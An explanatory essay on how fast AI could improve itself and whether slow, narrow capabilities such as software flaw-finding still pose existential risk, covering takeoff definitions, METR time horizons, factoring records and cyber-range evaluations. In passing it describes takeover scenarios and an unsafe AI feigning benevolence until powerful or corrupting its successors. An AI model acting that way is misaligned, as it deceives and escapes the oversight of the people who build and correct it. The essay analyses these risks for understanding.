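# The speed of AI self-improvement and existential risk from narrow capabilities

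## The question and where it came from

AI systems increasingly help people build better AI systems. Researchers have disagreed for decades about how fast that process could go, and about whether the danger AI poses to humanity depends on that speed. Suppose, for example, that an AI system is good at one kind of task, finding flaws in software, and improves slowly, with several years between real gains. Does such a system threaten humanity's survival?

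One answer is that it is too slow to be dangerous. People would watch each gain arrive and would have years to repair their software, change the law or switch the system off. The slow scenario in *Superintelligence FAQ*, an explainer on a web forum, has the same shape on a larger scale. After AI reaches the level of an average human, people have fifty years to work alongside such systems, test and reprogram them and build institutions around them, so there is little point in planning now for what better-equipped people will handle later. A commenter in another forum thread, *Why are we worried about ASI if current techniques will not lead* to an intelligence explosion, compressed the sceptic's position into a phrase: the world is "safe by default, because we'll figure it out as we go." (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.)

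The opposite answer is that speed is irrelevant. A system that can break into any power grid on earth is about as dangerous whether it took two weeks or twenty years to learn how. Sotala (2016) argued roughly this in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*. A hard takeoff, meaning a very quick rise from human-level AI to something far beyond it, would be enough to let an AI take control of the world, but Sotala denied that it was necessary. On this view, the better question is which skills an AI would need and how good it would have to be at them relative to humans.

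Neither answer is obvious. The first leaves out what people would do with the extra years. Time between gains helps only if somebody notices the danger, gets others to agree on a remedy and carries it out before the next gain. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, Krakovna (2015) doubted that academia or governments could keep up even with an AI that took years to reach human level or beyond. Slow gains are also not necessarily small, since a system that improves once in five years may still improve by a lot when it does.

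The problem with the second answer is the word "relative". Sotala's condition is that an AI's skill at attack must overcome humanity's defences, which can also improve. The skill that finds a flaw for an attacker can find the same flaw for the software's owner, who can then fix it. If the skill grows over ten years, owners have ten years to make repairs before it peaks, but only a week if it arrives in a week. How good the attacker has to be therefore still depends partly on how fast it got good.

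### Existential risk, capability and self-improvement

"Threatens humanity's survival" needs a more exact meaning, and the usual one comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) called a risk existential if the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential." An all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have qualified, in Bostrom's view, but a smaller nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not, because humanity as a whole could recover from it. An AI that shut down hospitals across a continent for a month would cause a terrible disaster but still fall well short of this definition.

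Bostrom's definition of existential risk has no time limit, so it can cover harm from a slow AI. Bostrom included a category, "whimpers", for civilisations that lose what people value gradually but irrevocably. He also judged risk by what people knew at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom counted ignition as an existential risk at that time because nobody could then rule it out. So the lack of a detailed account of how a slow AI would kill everyone is not enough to conclude that it poses no existential risk.

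A narrow capability is skill at one kind of task, such as playing chess. A broad capability is skill across most of the tasks that matter in the economy and the physical world. An AI would need broad capability to run a factory unaided, because it would have to order parts, program and repair the machines, and negotiate with suppliers. Krakovna, a machine learning researcher, applied the distinction to whole systems, using "narrow AI" for those that do well at specific tasks and "general AI" for those that could do most of what humans can. It is safer to apply it to capabilities, because one system can improve quickly at some skills while hardly improving at others.

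Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build better AI still. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term very broadly. He applies it where humans still do almost all of the work and where AI does all of it, to an AI that edits its own files as well as one that builds a new system from scratch, and even to loops whose gains soon fizzle out. A modest example is an AI that designs a faster method of multiplying matrices, the arithmetic on which neural networks run. If developers use the method to train a more capable successor, and the successor finds further efficiency gains, the process counts as recursive self-improvement. Under this definition, "recursive" does not imply any particular pace. An AI can also improve without being part of such a loop. The slow flaw-finder is not part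 of one unless its skill at finding flaws helps to build the next flaw-finder.

### From Good's argument to a fast catastrophe

The idea goes back to Irving John Good, a British mathematician who broke codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. In a 1959 IBM research lecture, which Stafforini quotes on a personal website, Good said that once people had a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He said it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

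*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument the form that people still quote. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then be an "intelligence explosion", and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind." Ord notes that the argument implies a repeated process, in which the first machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including AI design.

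Good was more hopeful about an ultraintelligent machine than most of the writers who took up the idea. His paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early, so he saw delay itself as a danger. He also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of quotations from the paper. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Quotations often drop this proviso, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper give it in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

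Good's argument does not specify how fast machines improve. It holds whether each machine takes a day or ten years to design its successor, and human intelligence is eventually left far behind in both cases. An explosion requires the further claim that gains do not become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. The argument also starts from about as broad a capability as anyone could define. A machine that only finds software flaws is not ultraintelligent in Good's sense, and because it does not design machines, the argument does not directly apply to it.

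Later writers added the ideas of catastrophe and rapid self-improvement. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of this line of thought, lists among its defenders the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell and the philosophers David Chalmers and Bostrom. Bostrom's 2002 paper already contained a version of the catastrophe, in which people ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. That scenario requires the machine to have an enormous advantage over humans, but not to have gained it quickly.

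By the end of that decade, speed had become central to the debate. Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued about it at length in late 2008 and held a public debate in 2011. In between, Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), set out its case in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010). The paper described two opposing pressures: every improvement makes AI better at finding improvements, but the easiest ones are found first. Yudkowsky and his colleagues admitted that the resulting rate was hard to estimate but gave reasons to expect a high one. If software was the bottleneck, as they thought most of the field believed, cheap hardware would accumulate while researchers looked for the right program, and whoever found it could run many copies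 at great speed. They also argued that humans are merely the first species able to build a technological civilisation, and possibly the least intelligent that could, which suggests that much greater intelligence is possible. An AI with humanlike research ability might then reach superintelligence "more rapidly than researchers and policy-makers can develop adequate safety measures."

Speed becomes dangerous in that last clause, where "fast" means faster than the people responsible can act. The same paper also raises a worry that has little to do with speed. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, and a machine could in principle keep that up for ten years as easily as for ten days.

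Forecasters at the AI Futures Project now defend the fast version. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they expect AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years and to come out of it with abilities that make most current claims about what AI cannot do irrelevant. They accept, with some reservations, their public image as the "AI will be fast" people.

### Speed becomes a premise

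Alexander Kruel, who posted on the forum LessWrong under the name XiXiDu, attacked the fast version while it was still fairly new. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011), Kruel expected no sudden breakthrough to general intelligence. People would instead have to "painstakingly optimize our expert systems step by step over long periods", expert systems being programs with a single field of competence. This is very nearly the slow flaw-finder. Kruel asked, as a sign of how far off anything quicker was, why nobody had yet seen a program teach itself chess from nothing but the rules. (A later commenter was able to reply that one now had.)

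Around the same time, another forum user, utilitymonster, asked in *What is the best compact formalization of the argument for AI risk* for the most compact statement of the opposing case. The post's own first premise was that the most powerful AI would at some point go very quickly from harmless to superintelligent. Kruel's reply, *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (March 2012), asked whether the Singularity Institute deserved donations and broke the case for an intelligence explosion into five premises that would all have to be true. Three of them are that "fast, and therefore dangerous, recursive self-improvement" is logically possible, that it is physically possible, and that it is economically feasible.

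That "therefore" makes speed sufficient for danger but not necessary, so slow development could still be dangerous. Doubts about speed were a fair objection to the Singularity Institute's case if it rested on speed, but they don't affect a case that rests on something else. To conclude that slow development is safe, Kruel needed a separate reason, and tentatively suggested that with gradual and controllable development, people "might be able to learn from small-scale mistakes".

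Three years later, Krakovna complained about this gap. Sceptics, Krakovna wrote, tend to interpret every worry about AI as a worry about an intelligence explosion, and dismiss it because they find an explosion far-fetched. Krakovna thought an explosion fairly likely but expected general AI to pose an existential risk even if one were impossible. That claim is about broad capability, and it does not settle whether a system with one slowly growing skill would pose such a risk.

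### Three separate questions

Much of the confusion comes from treating three separate questions as one: whether AI can improve itself, how fast it can do so, and whether the harm depends on that speed.

Ord gives a qualified yes to the question of whether AI can improve itself. AI has already found better methods for training neural networks and helped to write the code of new AI systems, with people still doing much of the work. Such self-improvement could happen at almost any speed. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence and directs nearly all of the criticism at the growth rates. By the paper's arithmetic, a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2 percent growth a year, but twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. In a model that Bostrom published in 2014, it takes under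 eighteen months. Thorstad reasonably doubts that large multiples of "intelligence" have a clear enough meaning, but the differences in time do not depend on that. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, separates how capable AI could eventually become from how easily it could get there. Even if AI could become extremely capable, it might do so very slowly.

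Whether harm depends on speed is a harder question, because speed doesn't affect all the reasons for worry in the same way. Ord worries that self-improvement could push capabilities ahead of safety research and of society's ability to understand what is happening. It could also make the jump from one model to the next so large that people never get to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. And it could turn a lead of a few months over a rival into a winning one. Each of these worries shrinks if the process is slower. But Ord also fears that a single unaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with those of its makers, could deliberately corrupt all of its successors. A slower process would pass on the corruption just as reliably, and would only give people more time in which they might catch it.

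The slow flaw-finder is useful because it holds most of this fixed. Human engineers may be making every improvement, so it does not matter whether AI can improve itself, and progress is slow by assumption. The remaining question is whether a skill that grows this slowly could still do permanent harm, which depends on how strong it becomes, how strong the defences are by then and how long people take to react. One can then let AI take over the engineers' work, shorten the time between gains from years to months and then to days, and see whether, and at what point, the answer changes.

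## What "fast" and "slow" mean

People who disagree about how fast AI will improve are often talking about different quantities. The timeline is the time from now until AI reaches a given level, such as rough parity with humans. Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. Progress is continuous if it roughly follows what people would have extrapolated from the past, and discontinuous if it jumps. A fourth measure compares the speed of AI progress with the speed of the people who must respond to it. A month is plenty of time for a company that can patch its software overnight, but a parliament may need longer.

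### Takeoff by the clock

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classified takeoffs by clock time. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The period begins with roughly human-level AI. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, which catalogues rival usages, puts its end at a machine intelligence "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". Bostrom expected a slow takeoff to give governments time to react and developers time to test systems of gradually increasing power. He expected that people could do very little once a fast one had begun.

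Bostrom also offered a formula for what sets the pace:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that engineers or the system itself put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide from 2014, collects Bostrom's examples of high and low recalcitrance. It is high for organisations, since people put vast effort into improving them but the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. It could be low for computer hardware, because a project with money can buy more. For AI algorithms, it might drop suddenly if researchers were missing only one key insight.

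Bostrom expected optimization power to rise once AI reached human level, at first because success attracts money and people, and later because the AI itself would do much of the work. He used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system's own actions become the main driver of its improvement. Ordinary tools are far from that point. The guide gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 percent faster at finding things. If Google's employees spend half a percent of their working hours searching, the change saves them 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast.

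AI companies now get much more help than that from their own products. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. By that count, agents supply about three quarters of the effort. This doesn't show that OpenAI has reached the crossover, because a day spent on a routine fix counts as much as a day spent choosing what to build. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

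Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, wrote Bostrom's formula as a differential equation. Let I be intelligence, and let optimization power be αI + β, where αI is the system's own contribution and β is that of outsiders such as human researchers. If recalcitrance stays at a constant k, then

dI/dt = (αI + β) / k

Intelligence then grows exponentially, and its doubling time settles at a constant. But recalcitrance may rise in proportion to intelligence, because the system finds the easy improvements first. In that case, intelligence grows by a fixed amount per year, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. Benthall took this as a reason, though not a decisive one, to doubt an intelligence explosion. Bostrom gave no units for these terms, so the formula cannot tell us how many years a takeoff would last. He judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely and a slow one possible.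 The reading-group guide, which is based on the same chapter, did not accept his argument.

The formula is still useful for thinking about a narrow capability such as finding software flaws. A system may improve slowly at this because the problem is hard, in which case progress may stay slow for a long time. If the reason is instead that hardly anyone has been trying, progress could speed up as soon as a company or government funds the work or assigns a few thousand AI agents to it.

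### Takeoff by the economy

The time from "human-level" to "superintelligent" AI is hard to measure because both terms are vague. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed using world output instead. He defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for historical precedents for the fast pattern, meaning a doubling in some number of years with no earlier doubling in four times as many, and found them only before 3000 BC.

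A takeoff that is slow in this sense would still feel fast to people living through it. Output must grow about 19 percent a year to double in four years, compared with a usual rate of around 3 percent. According to CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff*, Christiano has compared such a takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. In the year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, total output doubles from two units to four. But over the previous four years, AI output had grown from almost nothing to one unit, which, with a little growth in human output, had already doubled the total. The takeoff therefore counts as slow even though AI output grew 81-fold in those four years.

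"Slow" here means something closer to "smooth". The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to this usage because a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sudden one. Weaker systems that already help with AI research would make stronger ones arrive sooner.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of comments and discussion, Yudkowsky objected to how Christiano had described the disagreement. Christiano had said it was about what happens before superintelligence. In a slow takeoff, AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner, while in a fast one, growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30. Yudkowsky replied that "sooner" only means sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and the two sides disagree about when that would be. Measured from 2021, he said, people who expect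 a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects later. He also didn't expect a year of 3,000 percent growth. He expected growth to stay at around 5 percent until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He thought growth would stay low because rules and bureaucracy keep new technology out of the economy for years. For example, people could already design a vaccine in a day, and designing one in an hour would hardly get it to patients any earlier. He thought an AI able to push past such obstacles would already be dangerous.

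One can reject that extreme forecast and still accept the point about measurement. World output reflects what people make and sell. An AI that can break into every power grid adds nothing to output while its owner, or the AI itself, waits to use that ability. A narrow capability could therefore pass a dangerous threshold during years of ordinary growth. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggests measuring progress in physical technology, but that measure could miss it too.

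### Soon and slow, late and fast

Timelines and takeoff speeds vary separately. If AI reaches roughly human level in 2029 and needs another thirty years to go far beyond it, the timeline is short but the takeoff is slow. A fast takeoff could also follow a long timeline, with AI not reaching human level until 2075 but far surpassing every human three days later. People who hear that "AI is coming fast" would probably picture the 2029 case, but people in the 2075 case would have far less time to deal with what they had built.

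A takeoff's speed doesn't determine whether it is continuous. The thirty years after 2029 could bring steady small gains, or twenty-nine years of little progress and then a leap. CeSIA points out that even a very fast takeoff can be continuous if it follows a pattern that people could have predicted. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes researcher Katja Grace's method for measuring a jump, which is to count how many years of progress at the earlier pace would have produced the same improvement.

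Some people would accept less time before takeoff in exchange for a slower takeoff. Altman (2023), in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, wrote that many people at OpenAI, the company he runs, thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. (By AGI, artificial general intelligence, he meant AI systems generally smarter than humans.) Part of the reasoning was that spare hardware would build up during a long wait, which Yudkowsky and colleagues had already given as a reason to expect rapid progress. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which sets out the case without fully endorsing it, adds that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before. Safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, and regulators, who tend to react to what they can see, would have something to react to. A commenter replied that takeoff speed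 depends mostly on the technology, so no company can simply choose a slow takeoff.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, distinguishes the time until developers could deploy AGI from a deliberate pause before deploying it. His models include only the interests of people alive now. For many model settings, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years, because Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest once researchers have the real system to study. The AI Futures Project would instead slow development. In July 2026, it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Whether either delay is long enough depends on how much people can get done during it.

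### Speed relative to the people who respond

*Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes defining the speed of a takeoff by how much useful safety work people can do between human-level AI and superintelligence. If automated programming made every computer scientist a hundred times as productive, a four-month takeoff would leave room for as much of their work as about thirty-three years does today. The post suggests counting AI safety papers as one crude measure. A commenter pointed out that nobody knows how much work the problem needs, so nobody can say whether a given amount is enough.

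Response time, the time people need to notice a danger, decide what to do and carry it out, is a rougher measure but easier to apply to a particular danger. Better tools shorten some of this time, but they help much less when a legislature has to reach agreement or technicians have to visit ten thousand sites. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an intelligence explosion would demand decisions much faster than human institutions are built to make them.

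Response time also varies enormously between dangers. A program's owner might fix a single flaw in days. Passing a law on who may use a flaw-finding system, and getting companies to comply, might take two years. Replacing the old control equipment in a continent's power stations and waterworks might take twenty years.

People may not respond equally quickly to fast and slow dangers. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff to spread concern through society, perhaps multiplying total safety work by hundreds. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* considers it more plausible that people would become less concerned, dismissing the warnings as alarmist as AI spreads gradually and nothing terrible happens. If so, slower progress could also lengthen the response time, because people would take longer to notice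 the danger.

### A tenfold gain

Suppose an AI system becomes dangerous only once it can find ten times as many serious software flaws in a day as it does now. A tenfold gain takes about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10). That would take about 16.6 years if the skill doubled every five years, but about 12 months if it doubled every 3.6 months, which is roughly the recent pace for the length of software tasks that AI can complete.

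If the skill has a doubling time D and people take time R to respond, the skill grows by a factor of 2^(R/D) before they finish.

| Doubling time | Time to a tenfold gain | Growth during a two-year response | Growth during a twenty-year response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 16.6 years | 1.3-fold | 16-fold |
| 3.6 months | 12 months | about 100-fold | about 10²⁰-fold |

If people need two years, the system that doubles every five years has improved by only about a third when they finish, and they have more than fourteen years to spare. The system that doubles every 3.6 months became dangerous a year before they were done. If people need twenty years, both systems get there first, the slower one by more than three years. (The last figure in the table is not a forecast, since no such trend could run for twenty years. It only shows how hopeless a twenty-year response would be at that pace.)

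A system whose capability doubles every five years is slow if the remedy takes two years and too fast if it takes twenty. People can respond before a tenfold gain only if the doubling time is longer than about seven months for a two-year response, or about six years for a twenty-year response. Readers therefore can't judge an AI system's risk from the word "slow" unless they also know what people have to do in the meantime and how long that takes.

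These figures assume that people begin work on a remedy immediately. If they notice nothing until the skill has doubled once, five of the 16.6 years will have passed, and a remedy that takes another twelve years will come slightly too late.

The figures also assume smooth growth. A developer might release no improvement for years and then a version ten times better. By Grace's measure, that jump equals about 16.6 years of progress for a system that had been doubling every five years, but only about one year for one that had been doubling every 3.6 months. A jump of a given size therefore disrupts plans based on the past trend more when that trend was slow. People who had expected to have sixteen years to replace their equipment could have no time left once the new version is released.

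## How long single capabilities have taken to improve

The flaw-finder that needs several years for each real gain is a made-up example and may not resemble any system anyone is building. Real skills have taken anywhere from a few months to half a century to improve substantially. Much of the difference depends on who does the improving and how long it takes to find out whether an attempt worked.

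### Fifty years of chess, then four hours

Games have the longest records. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a larger gap between two players means the stronger one should win more often. Beginners have about 800 points, and the highest human rating on record is 2,882. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), programs took about 49 years to get from beginner level to superhuman level. That averages roughly 42 points a year, so a typical year's best program would have scored only about 56 percent against the previous year's. At that pace, people who followed computer chess could anticipate the world champion's defeat well in advance.

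*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), from the same group, also give figures of decades.

| Game | Human beginner to superhuman | Superhuman to the best play reached by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 49 years | about 11 years |
| Draughts | about 38 years | 13 years, ending in perfect play |
| Go | more than 30 years | 3 years |

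Decades were never a universal rule, though. In classifying the photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, programs went from the level of an untrained human to that of a trained one in three years, by the count of AI Impacts (2020). (That range is probably narrower than the one from beginner to chess champion, so the comparison flatters image classification a little.)

In December 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Kruel had asked to see this in 2011. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, after about four hours of training. It played about 44 million games over the full nine-hour run.

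The 49 years and the four hours measure different things. Over the 49 years, people wrote better search methods, encoded what strong players know and waited for faster machines. The four hours cover only one system's training, after researchers had designed the learning method and DeepMind had supplied about 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. Generating four hours' worth of those games on a single chip would have taken more than two years. AlphaZero also got better only at playing, not at designing chess programs, so any gain beyond what its training method could deliver had to come from DeepMind's researchers.

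Slow progress by human engineers is weak evidence about how fast a system will improve once someone finds a way for it to practise alone. Chess suits such practice unusually well because a computer can check the result of every game immediately, with almost no computation. Much of software security is similar, since an AI can attack a copy of a program, see whether the attack worked and try again a moment later.

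### A factoring record that stood still for six years

The record for factoring large numbers shows that a slow trend can mislead even when no system is teaching itself. RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. To measure that difficulty, the company behind RSA published a list of challenge numbers. From 2020, the largest one publicly factored was 829 bits long.

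On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu announced the factors of the 862-bit number RSA-260 (Cook 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Lu works at Cognition, which makes an AI coding agent, and *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (kjfriedo) credits AI agents and graphics processors (GPUs) with helping to set the record. Sixteen days later, the Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis factored the 896-bit number RSA-896, and *RSA-896* (Weis 2026) names Anthropic's model Claude as a partner in the work. Extrapolating from the previous six years would not have predicted either result.

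How large was the jump? The best known method for ordinary computers is the general number field sieve. The work it needs for a number N grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, an 896-bit number takes about 6.7 times as much work as an 829-bit one. Spread evenly over six and a half years, that increase would be one doubling every 2.4 years. So the burst in September produced about as much progress as a fairly slow, steady trend would have over the same period.

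The obstacle had mostly been a shortage of effort. In Bostrom's formula, this is low optimization power, which people could easily have mistaken for high recalcitrance. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) explains that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs. The job then took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, so more than a thousand GPUs were running at a time. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that these GPUs were idle ones. The software and the chips already existed, and the agents supplied the engineering labour to put them together. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks such records, also attributes the 2026 results to faster engineering rather than new mathematics.

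Extrapolating from the burst would be just as wrong. Sixteen days is the gap between results from two different companies. It doesn't show how long an AI takes to produce a better one, since Claude did not improve at factoring in that time and neither result helped to build a better AI. Nobody tested how long good engineers without AI would have needed to adapt the software. The supply of idle machines is also limited. Once a project has taken all the spare GPUs it can find, factoring a larger number takes more money or more time.

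The record's implications for security depend on how far away the dangerous threshold is. By the same formula, a 1,024-bit key, a size now due for retirement, takes about 30 times as much work as RSA-896. That is roughly 900 GPU-years, or about a month for an organisation with 10,000 suitable GPUs, if memory isn't a limit. A 2,048-bit key, the current standard, takes about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896. If the amount of work attackers could do doubled every year, they would need about 35 years to reach that level, unless someone found a better method or built a large enough quantum computer.

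### Tasks that take people hours

Factoring records depend on computers as well as on AI. The best-known measure of AI models' own skill comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them. METR times people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. It estimates how each model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the human task time at which that chance is 50 percent. A one-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may finish much sooner.

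In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new, harder set of tasks whose answers METR can check. That is about 4.75 doublings in twenty months, or one every 4.2 months. The paper estimates the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. METR (2026) had found a doubling time of about seven months in its original data, from 2019 to 2025. Part of the speedup may come from AI's contribution to AI research, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses at length.

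In January 2026, when the best model's horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months a new model reached about twelve hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative and gave the uncertainty range around the twelve hours as 5.3 to 66. The November figure of 27 hours is not far above that forecast, although METR measured it on harder tasks.

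A range that wide is a reason for caution about the number of hours. The measurements are weakest for long tasks, because paying experts to spend days on each one is expensive. For the version of the test released in January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. If the true horizon in November were about 12 hours (27 divided by 2.3), a trend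 that doubles every 3.6 months would reach 27 hours in a little over four months.

Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as thirty-minute tasks. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

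Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes a more damaging criticism. Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their staff actually give to AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap alone doesn't show that progress is slow, because if horizons on real work grew at METR's rate, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about eighteen months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. If that continues, the gap will keep widening, and the 3.6-month doubling time will describe test tasks better than it describes work. Five months of data from one company are too little to settle this, and Naam's projections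 introduce further error by converting scores on another index into task lengths.

There is good reason to expect such a difference, because it is easy to train a model by reinforcement learning when a computer can verify the answer. The model tries many answers, and developers reward the ones that succeed. AlphaZero learned in much the same way. Epoch AI, a research group, found recent acceleration on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can verify answers. Judgement is harder to reward. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that the group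 sets for its employees.

However, a low score measures a skill at only one point in time, so it isn't evidence of slow improvement. Estimating the rate of improvement takes several measurements over time. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but the record is too short to give a reliable doubling time.

### Breaking into networks

Finding and using weaknesses in computer systems, a skill much closer to the slow flaw-finder's, has improved about as fast as any skill that people have measured. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on it. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level exercises. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

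Such exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attack requires many steps in a row. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through without help. One range simulates a small, weakly defended company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

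AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, a typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

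The conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test can't show whether a model would escape detection or do lasting damage on a live network. AISI also has no exact measure of how much harder Zero Energy is than the April range, so nobody can calculate a growth rate from the two results.

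AISI bases its growth rate on task length, as METR does. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models then beat both trends by a wide margin, but the institute does not know whether they mark a new, faster trend. Even with a doubling time of 4.7 months, a tenfold gain takes less than sixteen months, compared with more than sixteen years for the slow flaw-finder.

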